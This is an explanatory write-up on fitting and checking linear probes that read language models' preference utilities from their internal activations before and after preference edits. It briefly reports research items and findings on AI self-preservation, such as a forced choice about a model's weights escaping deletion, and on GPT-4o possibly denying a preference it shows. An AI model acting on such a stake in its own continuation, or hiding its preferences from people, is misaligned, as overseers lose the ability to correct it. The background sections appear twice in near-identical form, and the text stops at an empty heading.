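# Linear probes for language model utilities before and after a preference edit

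## Background: choices, utilities, activations and linear probes

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. If researchers have a model choose between two tasks, and repeat this with thousands of pairs, its choices usually form a rough ranking. They can turn the ranking into a number for each task, called its utility. They can often also estimate a task's utility without asking the model to choose, by applying a simple formula called a linear probe to the values the model computes internally while it processes the task's text.

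Suppose a developer retrains a model that used to pick geometry problems over sonnets, and it now picks sonnets. A probe fitted before the retraining may score sonnets above geometry problems in the retrained model, which would mean it tracks the new preferences. It may still score geometry problems higher. Or its scores may match neither ranking, in which case the probe is useless until someone refits it. There is little direct evidence on which of these to expect. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests on retrained models, and the results support opposite conclusions.

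### Forced choices

The usual method of collecting the choices comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 500 one-line descriptions of possible events, some personal ("You receive a kayak"), some political, and a few very large in scale (an asteroid strike), and presented pairs of them to 23 models. They introduced the two lines as observations about the state of the world, asked the model which implied state it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". In one pair, option A is that OpenAI's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) escape permanent deletion, and option B is "You save a child from terminal illness." This format is called forced choice because the model can't answer that it has no preference.

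The things to rank can be tasks as well as events. Gilg and colleagues had their models choose which of two tasks to carry out, from a pool of 6,000 that included real chat requests, competition mathematics and requests for harmful help. Here, "item" means either an event or a task.

A single answer is weak evidence of a preference, because a model can answer the same prompt with A on one run and B on the next. In most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues therefore ran each prompt ten times at the default level of randomness. They also swapped the options, so that the child came first and the weights second, and pooled the counts. If the model picks the child in nine of ten runs in one order and seven of ten in the other, they record a 0.8 preference for saving the child. When Gilg and colleagues measured utilities, they used fewer prompts by showing each pair in only one order, chosen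 at random. This evens out the effect of position across the whole set of pairs, but not within any one pair.

Five hundred items make 124,750 possible pairs, so asking about each pair ten times would take about 1.25 million queries. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection of pairs, fitted provisional utilities, and then kept adding pairs of items that had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. Comparing items with similar utilities is more informative because the result is harder to predict. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats the procedure, counts a reply that is neither A nor B as half a vote for each option, so a refusal looks like indifference.

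### From choices to utilities

To get from percentages to one number per item, researchers fit a Thurstonian model. The idea is old. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces it to the law of comparative judgment that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. An item o does not have one fixed utility. Its utility U(o) follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o):

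U(o) ~ N(μ(o), σ²(o))

For each question, the chooser behaves as though it drew one value from the curve for x and another from the curve for y, and took the item with the higher draw. If the draws are independent, their difference is also normal. Its mean is μ(x) − μ(y) and its variance is σ²(x) + σ²(y). The probability of choosing x over y is the probability that this difference comes out above zero:

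P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose item x has mean 1.0, item y has mean 0.2, and both have variance 0.25. The gap between the means is 0.8, and the square root of the summed variances is about 0.71, so z is 0.8 divided by 0.71, or about 1.13. Φ(1.13) is about 0.87, so the formula predicts that the model will choose x in about 87 of 100 runs. If the items were noisier, with variances of 1, the probability would fall to about 0.71.

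A computer searches for the means and variances that make the observed choices most probable. From here on, "elicited utility" means the fitted mean for an item. The search returns numbers for any data, even the answers of a model that picks at random, so the numbers are informative only if they also predict choices left out of the fit. If a model firmly chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, no three numbers can reproduce those choices. Mazeika and colleagues measure how coherent a model's preferences are by how well the utilities fit, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) observes that they treat the remaining inconsistency as random variation.

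The zero point and unit of the fitted numbers are arbitrary. Adding 5 to both means in the example leaves the gap at 0.8, and if both means are multiplied by 10 and both variances by 100, the division still gives 1.13. These versions all give the same choice probabilities, so we couldn't tell them apart from any set of choices. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves the same thing for a related choice model. Researchers therefore have to pick a convention, and they pick different ones. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fixes every item's σ at 1, so the 87% preference above would need a gap of 1.6 instead of 0.8. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* shifts the utilities so that they average zero, while *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), which deals with prices, assigns zero to buying nothing.

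Utilities fitted before and after a change to the model are on different scales, so a utility of 1.3 in both fits doesn't show that the model values the item equally. Comparisons therefore use rankings or the Pearson correlation r, which doesn't depend on the zero or unit of either scale. If two lists of numbers are plotted against each other, r is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when the lists have no linear relation. Gilg and colleagues likewise standardise each set of utilities before comparing topics, because a fit is "identifiable only up to an affine transform", meaning up to a shift and a stretch. If a change made every item more attractive by the same amount, forced choices would not reveal it.

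### Activations and probes

Before a model can process a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the token's list and the lists of earlier tokens to compute an adjustment, which it adds to the token's list. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation here means the residual stream at one token after one layer. In Gemma-3-27B, the open Google model that Gilg and colleagues used for most of their experiments, an activation is a list of 5,376 numbers. The model has about sixty layers, so even a short prompt produces thousands of activations, and researchers have to choose which ones to use.

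Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so it makes sense to probe near the end of the prompt. For Gemma, Gilg and colleagues chose the special token that closes the user's turn, by which point the model has processed the whole task description but has not yet begun to answer.

A linear probe is a weighted sum. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

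score = w · x + b

With a toy activation of three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (0.5, 0.2, −1) and a constant of 0.1, the score is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.4. A real probe for Gemma does the same with 5,376 weights. Researchers find the weights by taking items whose elicited utilities they already know and adjusting w and b until the scores come close to those utilities. (How they keep so many weights from simply memorising the items is a matter of fitting method.)

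The activations are recorded while the model processes one item at a time, without an alternative to compare it with. The probe therefore scores each item separately, and the items are compared afterwards using their scores. Because the probe is only a weighted sum of the activations, it can do little computation of its own. If it predicts the utilities of items it wasn't trained on, then most of the processing that distinguishes high-ranked items from low-ranked ones has already happened inside the model, though that processing may only involve recognising the topic.

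### Edits, frozen probes and refit probes

A preference edit is a deliberate change to what a model prefers. The least invasive kind is a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Gilg and colleagues put sentences such as "You adore cheese" before a task, and in other experiments used a paragraph describing a cruel or lazy character. Further training changes the weights, as when Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to choose more like a simulated citizens' assembly.

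A frozen probe is fitted before the edit and applied unchanged afterwards. Its w and b stay fixed, but the edited model computes new activations, so the probe's scores can change. A frozen probe can therefore follow a new preference that it was not fitted on. It can also fail, because the retrained model may no longer store the relevant information in the coordinates that the old weights use.

To make a refit probe, researchers put the forced choices to the edited model, fit new utilities, record new activations and find a new w and b. This takes thousands of questions, so it would be more practical if the frozen probe kept working.

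### Position, indifference and the meaning of "utility"

All of this rests on the forced choices, so it is a serious problem that models often choose by position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four models 1,200 pairs of summaries each, in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, the share of pairs on which they picked the same slot both times ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Judging summaries is a different task from ranking outcomes, and the rate depends heavily on the material. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* cites an audit of GPT-4o-mini, based on 20.3 million comparisons of places, in which the model's answers were consistent across the two orders 97% of the time.

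Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model picks the same letter whichever order the options come in when it is indifferent but has to choose. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they cut it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. On pairs where the models had no firm preference, GPT-4o tended towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, which correctly represents indifference. Across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to the averaged data predicted held-out choices markedly better.

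The money example shows that position determined the model's choices when the options were close in value. It doesn't show that the model was indifferent, because a small preference outweighed by a strong position habit would produce the same answers. The improved fit doesn't show indifference either, because averaging cancels a position habit whatever its cause.

*DIAL* (2026) handles the problem differently, by giving the order effect its own parameter. It adds a fixed amount to the model's score gap between two items when the better item comes first and subtracts the same amount when it comes second. A logistic curve (an S-shaped relative of Φ) then turns the total into a probability. If the true gap is 1 and the order effect is 3, the model picks the better item 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, which looks like near-indifference.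 Without the order effect, the same gap implies a 73% chance of picking the better item.

If the habit of choosing by position is equally strong for every pair, averaged preferences move towards the middle but keep their order, which is tolerable when later comparisons rely on rankings and correlations. But the habit can vary with the item. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined runs in which models picked between product descriptions, and found that Llama 3.1 70B decided by position in 72% of the cases involving descriptions it had written itself, against 26% of the others. It chose its own text at a rate of 0.83 where both orders agreed and 0.63 over all trials. Averaging would make that model appear to like its own writing less than other text that it likes no better.

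The fitted number may not reflect a value at all. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that such outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms". Their scoring was simpler than the original, but the unequal ranking still appeared on the four-point scale, so the scoring can't be why it disappeared on the five-point scale.

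I don't think that proves the model is neutral. A model trained not to rank nationalities would give the same result, and Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny such a preference if asked directly.

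## Background: choices, utilities, activations and linear probes

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. If researchers make a model choose between two tasks, and repeat this with thousands of pairs, its choices usually form a rough ranking. They can turn the ranking into a number for each task, called its utility. Often they can also estimate a task's utility without asking the model to choose, by applying a simple formula called a linear probe to the values the model computes internally while it processes the task's text.

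Suppose a model picks geometry problems over sonnets, and a developer retrains it to pick sonnets instead. Someone still has a probe fitted before the retraining and applies it to the retrained model. The probe may rank sonnets above geometry, which would mean it reads the new preferences. It may still rank geometry first. Or its scores may match neither ranking, in which case the probe is useless until someone fits it again. There is little direct evidence on which of these to expect. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran two tests on retrained models, and the results support opposite conclusions.

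### Forced choices

The usual way of collecting the choices comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 500 one-line descriptions of possible events, some personal ("You receive a kayak"), some political and a few enormous (an asteroid strike), and presented pairs of them to 23 models. They introduced the two descriptions as observations about the state of the world, asked the model which implied state it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". In one pair, option A is that OpenAI's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, escape permanent deletion, and option B is "You save a child from terminal illness." The method is called forced choice because the model can't answer that it has no preference.

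The things to rank can be tasks as well as events. Gilg and colleagues had their models choose which of two tasks to carry out, from a pool of 6,000 that included real chat requests, competition mathematics and requests for harmful help. Here, "item" means either an event or a task.

A model can answer the same prompt with A on one run and B on the next, so a single answer is weak evidence of a preference. In most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues therefore ran each prompt ten times at the default level of randomness. They also swapped the options, so that the child came first and the weights second, and pooled the counts from both orders. If the model picks the child in nine of ten runs in one order and seven of ten in the other, the pair is recorded as a 0.8 preference for saving the child. When Gilg and colleagues measured utilities, they showed each pair in only one order,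 chosen at random. This takes less compute and balances position across the whole set of pairs, but not within each pair.

Five hundred items make 124,750 possible pairs, so asking about each pair ten times would take about 1.25 million queries. Mazeika and colleagues instead started with a random selection of pairs, fitted provisional utilities, and then kept adding pairs of items that had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. Comparing items with very different utilities adds little information because the result is easy to predict. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats the procedure, counts a reply that is neither A nor B as half a vote for each option, so a refusal looks the same as indifference.

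### From choices to utilities

To get from percentages to one number per item, researchers fit a Thurstonian model. The idea is old. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces it to the law of comparative judgment that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. An item o does not have one fixed utility. Its utility U(o) follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o):

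U(o) ~ N(μ(o), σ²(o))

For each question, the chooser behaves as though it drew one value from the curve for x and another from the curve for y, and took the item with the higher draw. If the draws are independent, their difference is also normal. Its mean is μ(x) − μ(y) and its variance is σ²(x) + σ²(y). The probability of choosing x over y is the probability that this difference comes out above zero:

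P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, suppose item x has mean 1.0, item y has mean 0.2, and both have variance 0.25. The gap between the means is 0.8, and the variances sum to 0.5, whose square root is about 0.71. Dividing 0.8 by 0.71 gives about 1.13, and Φ(1.13) is about 0.87, so the formula predicts that the model will choose x in about 87 of 100 runs. If both variances were 1, the probability would fall to about 0.71, because noisier items make the choice less predictable.

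The fitting procedure finds the means and variances that make the recorded choices most probable, and each item's mean is its elicited utility. The procedure produces utilities for any data, even the answers of a model that picks at random, so the utilities are meaningful only if they also predict choices left out of the fit. If a model firmly chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, no three utilities can reproduce those choices. Mazeika and colleagues use the quality of the fit to measure how coherent a model's preferences are and, as *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) observes, treat any remaining inconsistency as random variation.

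The zero point and unit of the fitted numbers are arbitrary. Adding 5 to both means in the example leaves the gap at 0.8, and multiplying both means by 10 and both variances by 100 still gives 1.13 after the division. We could not distinguish these versions from any set of choices. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves the same thing for a related choice model. Researchers therefore have to pick a convention, and conventions differ. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fixes every item's σ at 1, under which the 87% preference above would need a gap of 1.6 instead of 0.8. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* shifts the utilities so that they average zero, while *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), which deals with prices, sets the utility of buying nothing to zero.

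Utilities measured before and after a model changes are on different scales, so a value of 1.3 both times means nothing. Comparisons therefore use rankings, or the Pearson correlation r, which ignores both the zero and the unit. If the old utilities are plotted against the new ones, r is 1 when the points form a rising straight line, −1 when they form a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Gilg and colleagues likewise standardise each set of utilities before comparing topics, because a fit is "identifiable only up to an affine transform", meaning up to a shift and a stretch. Forced choices would not reveal a change that made every item more attractive by the same amount.

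### Activations and probes

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment from the token's own list and the lists of the tokens before it, then adds the adjustment to the token's list. This running total is called the residual stream. In this report, an activation is the residual stream after one layer at one token. In Gemma-3-27B, the open Google model on which Gilg and colleagues ran most of their experiments, an activation is a list of 5,376 numbers. The model has about sixty layers, so even a short prompt produces thousands of activations, and researchers have to choose which ones to use.

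Since information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, the natural place to probe is near the end of the prompt. For Gemma, Gilg and colleagues chose the special token that closes the user's turn, when the model has processed the whole task description but has not yet begun to answer.

A linear probe is a weighted sum. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

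score = w · x + b

For a toy activation of three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), a probe with weights w = (0.5, 0.2, −1) and constant b = 0.1 gives a score of 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. A real probe for Gemma does the same calculation with 5,376 weights. Researchers adjust w and b until the scores for a set of items come close to the items' known elicited utilities, with safeguards against fitting only those items.

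When researchers record activations for a probe, they show the model one item at a time. The probe therefore scores each item separately, and researchers compare the scores afterwards. The probe is only a weighted sum of activations, so it can compute little itself. If it recovers the utilities of items it was not trained on, the model has already done most of the computation needed to tell high-ranked items from low-ranked ones, although that computation may only be recognising the topic.

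### Edits, frozen probes and refit probes

A preference edit is a deliberate change to what a model prefers. The lightest kind is a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Gilg and colleagues put sentences such as "You adore cheese" before a task, and in other experiments a paragraph describing a cruel or lazy character. Further training changes the weights. For example, Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model towards the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly.

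A frozen probe is fitted before the edit and applied unchanged afterwards. Its w and b stay fixed, but the edited model computes new activations, so the probe's scores can change. A frozen probe can therefore track a new preference that was absent from its fitting data. It can also fail, because a retrained model may no longer encode the relevant information in the coordinates that the old weights use.

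To make a refit probe, researchers give the edited model the forced choices, fit new utilities, record new activations and find a new w and b. This requires thousands of questions, which is one practical reason to want the frozen probe to keep working.

### Position, indifference and the meaning of "utility"

All of this depends on the forced choices, but models often choose by position, and the effect can be too large to dismiss. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four models 1,200 pairs each, in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, they picked the same slot both times on between 24% of pairs (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). Judging summaries is a different task from ranking outcomes, and the rate depends heavily on the material. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* cites an audit of GPT-4o-mini, with 20.3 million comparisons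 of places, in which the model's answers were 97% consistent across the two orders.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model has to choose between options it is indifferent to, it expresses that indifference by always picking the same letter. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they cut it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. On pairs where the models had no firm preference, GPT-4o tended towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, which correctly represents indifference. Across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to the averaged data predicted held-out choices markedly better than without averaging.

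The money example shows that position determined the model's choices when the options were close in value. It doesn't show that the model was indifferent, because a small preference overridden by a strong position habit would produce the same answers. The improved fit doesn't show indifference either, since averaging cancels a position habit whatever its cause.

*DIAL* (2026) handles the problem differently, by giving the order effect its own parameter. It adds this parameter to the score gap between two items when the better item comes first and subtracts it when the better item comes second. A logistic curve (S-shaped, like Φ) then converts the result into a probability. If the true gap is 1 and the order effect is 3, the model picks the better item 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, which looks like near-indifference, but without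 the order effect the same gap gives 73%.

If the habit of choosing by position is equally strong for every pair, averaging over both orders moves the measured preferences towards the middle without changing their ranking. That is tolerable when later comparisons rely on rankings and correlations. But the habit can vary with the item. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined runs in which models chose between product descriptions, and found that position decided Llama 3.1 70B's choice in 72% of the cases involving descriptions it had written itself, against 26% of the others. The model chose its own text in 83% of cases where both orders gave the same answer, and in 63% of all trials. Averaging would make its preference for its own writing look weaker than its preference for other text it liked no better.

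The fitted number may not represent a value at all. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about the same set of countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option for every pair. They conclude that such outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms". Their scoring was simpler than the original, but it still produced an unequal ranking on the four-point scale, so it can't explain why the ranking disappeared on the five-point scale.

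This result doesn't prove that the model has no underlying preference. Training a model not to rank nationalities would produce the same result, and Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny such a preference if asked directly. They also found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini barely changed when they translated the questions, added typos, changed the phrasing and option labels, or placed the questions inside long software logs. However, they did not test adding a neutral option. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

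Other papers find preferences less coherent than this. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, report significant incoherence in even the most capable models, though somewhat less when the models had time to reason. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes a "utility-behavior gap" in which offering models the outcomes they ranked highly did not improve their work. This would be surprising if the rankings reflected what motivates the models.

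Researchers can test a probe without settling this dispute, as long as "utility" means only a summary of a model's choices under one way of asking and doesn't imply that the model wants or feels anything. A probe that predicts utilities predicts those choices. If the researchers had allowed the answer "No preference", some of the utilities would have been different, and so would the probe.

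## How a utility probe is fitted and checked

Researchers have fitted utility probes in two ways. Mazeika and colleagues fit theirs directly to a model's choices between outcomes, such as a rise in interest rates or receiving a horse. Gilg and colleagues turn a model's choices between tasks into utilities, then fit the probe to those. A probe that works for tasks may not work for outcomes, because a model carries out the task it picks but only names the outcome it prefers.

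### Fitting a probe to choices between outcomes

The ordinary Thurstonian fit gives each outcome its own mean and variance, so 500 outcomes need 1,000 separate parameters, and knowing the utility of a kayak doesn't help predict the utility of a canoe. Mazeika and colleagues replace these parameters with the output of a linear probe. They give the model one outcome description, record the activation at some layer, and compute two weighted sums from it, one for the outcome's mean and one for its variance.

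The Thurstonian formula turns these means and variances into choice probabilities, and the researchers fit the probe's weights so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Each choice is between two outcomes, but the researchers collect activations with only one outcome in the model's input at a time.

In the conference version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues give a default of 2N log₂(N) pairs for N outcomes, which is about 9,000 pairs for 500 outcomes. With ten answers per pair in each order, that is roughly 180,000 answers per model.

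The accuracy of a set of utilities is the share of held-out pairs in which the outcome with the higher mean utility is also the one the model chose more often. Guessing would score 50%. Thurstonian utilities fitted without a probe score 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for a simulated model that answers at random. The probe's accuracy is near chance in the smallest model tested and approaches that of the fit without a probe in the largest.

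Under the definition, the probe is tested on held-out pairs, which is a weaker check than testing it on held-out outcomes. With 9,000 pairs and 500 outcomes, each outcome appears in about 36 pairs, so the probe may have been fitted on many other pairs containing the kayak or the horse before it is tested on a choice between them. A probe with thousands of weights could memorise the 500 outcomes individually. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the same problem in probes for word properties, which can score well by memorising individual words. The usual safeguard is a control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and check whether the probe learns those labels too. The equivalent here would be to shuffle the choices among the outcomes. The near-chance result in the smallest model suggests that memorising isn't the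 main explanation, although small models' choices are harder to predict by any method.

### Fitting a probe to the utilities of tasks

Gilg and colleagues fit a probe to predict each task's elicited utility from a model activation. To get this activation, they give the model the task by itself, as if a user had just sent it.

The 6,000 tasks come from five public collections, with 4,000 used to fit the probe, 1,000 to tune it and 1,000 to test it. The test utilities come from a separate run of the forced choices, so no single comparison affects both training and test utilities. If all the utilities came from one run, a test task could be compared with a training task, and a chance result in that comparison would shift the utilities of both.

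Gemma's activations have 5,376 coordinates, so the probe has more weights than there are tasks to fit them on. Plain least squares, which looks only for the smallest squared errors, could generally match all 4,000 utilities exactly, including whatever noise they contain, and would then do badly on new tasks. Gilg and colleagues use ridge regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

Σᵢ (w · xᵢ + b − μᵢ)² + α‖w‖²

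The first part adds up the squared gap between each training task's score and its utility μᵢ. The second part is a penalty on large weights, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Large weights can make a probe's score too sensitive to small changes in the activation. Suppose two coordinates both equal 1 on a training task. Weights of 100 and −99 give a score of 1, and so do weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so both pairs have the same least-squares error on this task. But the squared weights add up to 19,801 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so ridge regression penalises the first pair far more. If the coordinates are 1.1 and 1.0 on a new task, the first pair gives a score of 11 and the second gives 1.05.

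If α is too small, the probe fits noise, and if it is too large, all the weights shrink towards zero. Gilg and colleagues try several values and keep the one that predicts the 1,000 tuning tasks best. The choice hardly matters within a wide range. At one layer of Gemma, r on the tuning tasks was 0.865 with α at 1,000, 0.870 at 4,642 and 0.862 at 21,544.

Fitting in two stages is convenient because ridge regression is fast and any method can supply the utilities. But the standard version treats every utility as equally reliable, which can cause problems when some are noisy. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the same project, describes repeating the procedure on another model, GPT-OSS-120B, which declined to answer about a third of the comparisons involving harmful requests. The utilities for those tasks were probably noisy, and the probe predicted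 them better when the author left them out of the training data.

### Which token to use

Gilg and colleagues chose the end-of-turn token for Gemma after comparing it with two other tokens between the user's turn and the model's reply: the token that names the assistant as the next speaker and the last token before the reply. They also tried averaging over all the tokens of the task.

Gilg and colleagues chose token positions based on the probe's accuracy. On Gemma, the three boundary tokens gave values of r within 0.01 of each other, a difference too small to mean much, and the average over the task was visibly worse. On Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model from Alibaba, the two later tokens did slightly better, and they used the last one before the reply.

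A further experiment shows that information about the model's choice passes through the end-of-turn token. Gilg and colleagues ran Gemma on a pair of tasks, copied its activations at that token, and pasted them into a run with the same two tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the model's choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. Part of the effect depended only on the tasks' positions. On a smaller sample, where pasting normally reversed about 84% of choices, it still reversed about 31% when both tasks in the receiving prompt were unrelated to the originals. These activations come from prompts containing two tasks, so they are not the ones on which the probe was fitted.

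### How well the task probe predicts

On test tasks, the probe's scores correlate with the utilities at about r = 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. A linear fit to the scores therefore accounts for about 75% of the variance in utilities (r²) for Gemma and 89% for Qwen.

A perfect score isn't available, because the utilities are themselves estimates. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, which used 10,000 training tasks and about 15 comparisons per task, three repeat measurements of Gemma's utilities correlated with the original at 0.94. The probe in that version reached r = 0.86 and named the task the model would choose in 77% of pairs. The utilities themselves managed only about 87%, so most of the gap between 77% and 100% is noise or inconsistency in the choices and no fault of the probe. (An r of 0.86 and an accuracy of 77% describe the same probe, which is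 why Gilg's correlations can't be set beside Mazeika's percentages.)

### One item at a time

A reader of the earlier write-up asked whether the probe was detecting something simpler than preference, such as which of two texts the model was about to write about. The author replied that the probe can't be detecting this, because each activation comes from a prompt that contains only one task and doesn't mention a choice.

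It might seem that a probe fitted to pairs would capture something different, such as a comparison. For a linear probe it makes no difference, as Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, points out. Given separate activations for A and B, scoring their difference is the same as scoring each one and subtracting:

w · (x_A − x_B) = w · x_A − w · x_B

A linear probe can't show whether a model gives each item its own value or only compares items. The first version of Kirin's paper reported that a linear probe picked the reply people preferred 84.5% of the time. When Kirin measured again on the same model and data, the figure was about 61%. Kirin was studying human preferences between replies, so these numbers don't carry over to a model's own choices, but they are a useful warning about method.

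### What else the probe could be detecting

Gemma strongly prefers mathematics and fiction, and it avoids harmful requests. A probe's scores could therefore correlate with the utilities just because it recognises topics, even if it contains nothing about how the model ranks tasks. For example, it could give every mathematics problem a high score and every harmful request a low one. If an edit then made Gemma dislike mathematics, such a probe would still give mathematics problems high scores.

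The probe could also be detecting what people would call good. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) took language models' numerical summaries of short scenarios and found the single direction along which they varied most. In some models, position along that direction was about as accurate as a smaller model trained for the task at predicting which of two scenarios people would find more pleasant. The method used no data on the models' own preferences. Text about pleasant things differs from text about unpleasant things in a way a linear probe can use, and a chatbot trained to please people will tend to make choices that people approve of.

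In *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, Sainath (2026) had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters choose which of 15 groups, defined by race and gender, should benefit from a policy. Sainath then recorded the models' activations for neutral sentences, such as one about a Black woman walking to a grocery store, averaged them for each group, and fitted a ridge probe to the groups' utilities. To check the probe, Sainath predicted each group's utility using a probe fitted to the other 14 groups. These predictions accounted for up to 89% of the variation in utilities.

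All three models ranked women above men within every racial group, so a probe could partly predict utilities by detecting gender. Sainath measured the cosine between the utility direction and a gender direction, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was 0.37 to 0.50, compared with about 0.01 for two random directions with the same number of dimensions. The utility direction is clearly related to gender, though not identical to it. The probe has about 4,000 weights and was fitted to only 15 groups, so I would not put much trust in the exact figures.

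### Checking against the text alone

Gilg and colleagues test how well a task's wording alone predicts the utilities. They run each task through Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a separate model that turns text into a list of numbers summarising its content, and fit a linear probe from those numbers to the same utilities. The probes on Gemma's and Qwen's own activations beat this text-encoder baseline on both correlation and pairwise accuracy, and by more on unfamiliar topics.

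The baseline's performance depends heavily on the choice of encoder. The earlier write-up used one with only 22 million parameters, which reached r = 0.35 on topics left out of the fit, against 0.82 for Gemma's activations. A reader objected that this encoder was too small for a fair comparison and suggested the Qwen embeddings. With those, the baseline came close to the 0.63 reached by the pre-trained version of Gemma, before its training as a chatbot. A correlation of 0.63 accounts for about 40% of the variation, and 0.82 for about 67%. So content explains a good deal of the ranking, but the chatbot's activations add something.

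The probe's advantage over the encoder may not come from the model's valuation. Gemma has 27 billion parameters and may simply represent the tasks better than an 8-billion-parameter encoder does. The comparison with pre-trained Gemma doesn't settle this either, since the author concedes that chatbot training may just teach the model to gather information at the tokens before its reply. Gilg and colleagues also fit the encoder to the utilities, and they accept that it may pick up some evaluative structure. Beating the encoder is good evidence that the probe uses information the encoder can't supply, but it doesn't establish that the probe has found what the model likes.

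The same reader proposed a sharper test, which takes two models with different preferences and checks whether each model's activations predict its own utilities better than the other model's activations do. If prediction depended only on how well the activations describe the text, the stronger model's activations should predict both sets of utilities better. The author pointed out that models tend to have similar preferences, which makes the test hard to run.

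### Checking on unfamiliar topics

The other main check is whether the probe works on topics it was not fitted on. Gilg and colleagues sort the tasks into 14 topics, fit the probe on 13 and apply it to the one left out. They repeat this for every topic and pool the predictions. A probe that had learned only that mathematics tasks score high would have no basis for predicting scores on fiction tasks when fiction was left out.

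The correlation falls from 0.867 to 0.834 on Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 on Qwen. These drops are small enough to rule out a probe that merely memorises the average utility of each topic. The probe could still be detecting features that matter in all 14 topics, such as whether a request is harmful, is vague or has a definite answer.

The probe also gives different scores to true and false statements, although no one fitted it to do so. Across 500 true and 500 false statements, the average scores differ by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. Gilg and colleagues count this as evidence that the probe captures something general about evaluation, but it could equally mean that the probe partly detects truth, or whatever a well-trained assistant would approve of.

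The mix of tasks also matters, and it affected the probe's direction more than the utilities the probe predicts. Removing one of the five collections and refitting everything on Gemma left the utilities of the remaining tasks close to the originals (r of at least 0.931). The cosine between the old and new probe directions, however, fell as low as 0.705 when the collection removed was Alpaca, which contains everyday instructions.

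### Removing the direction and fitting again

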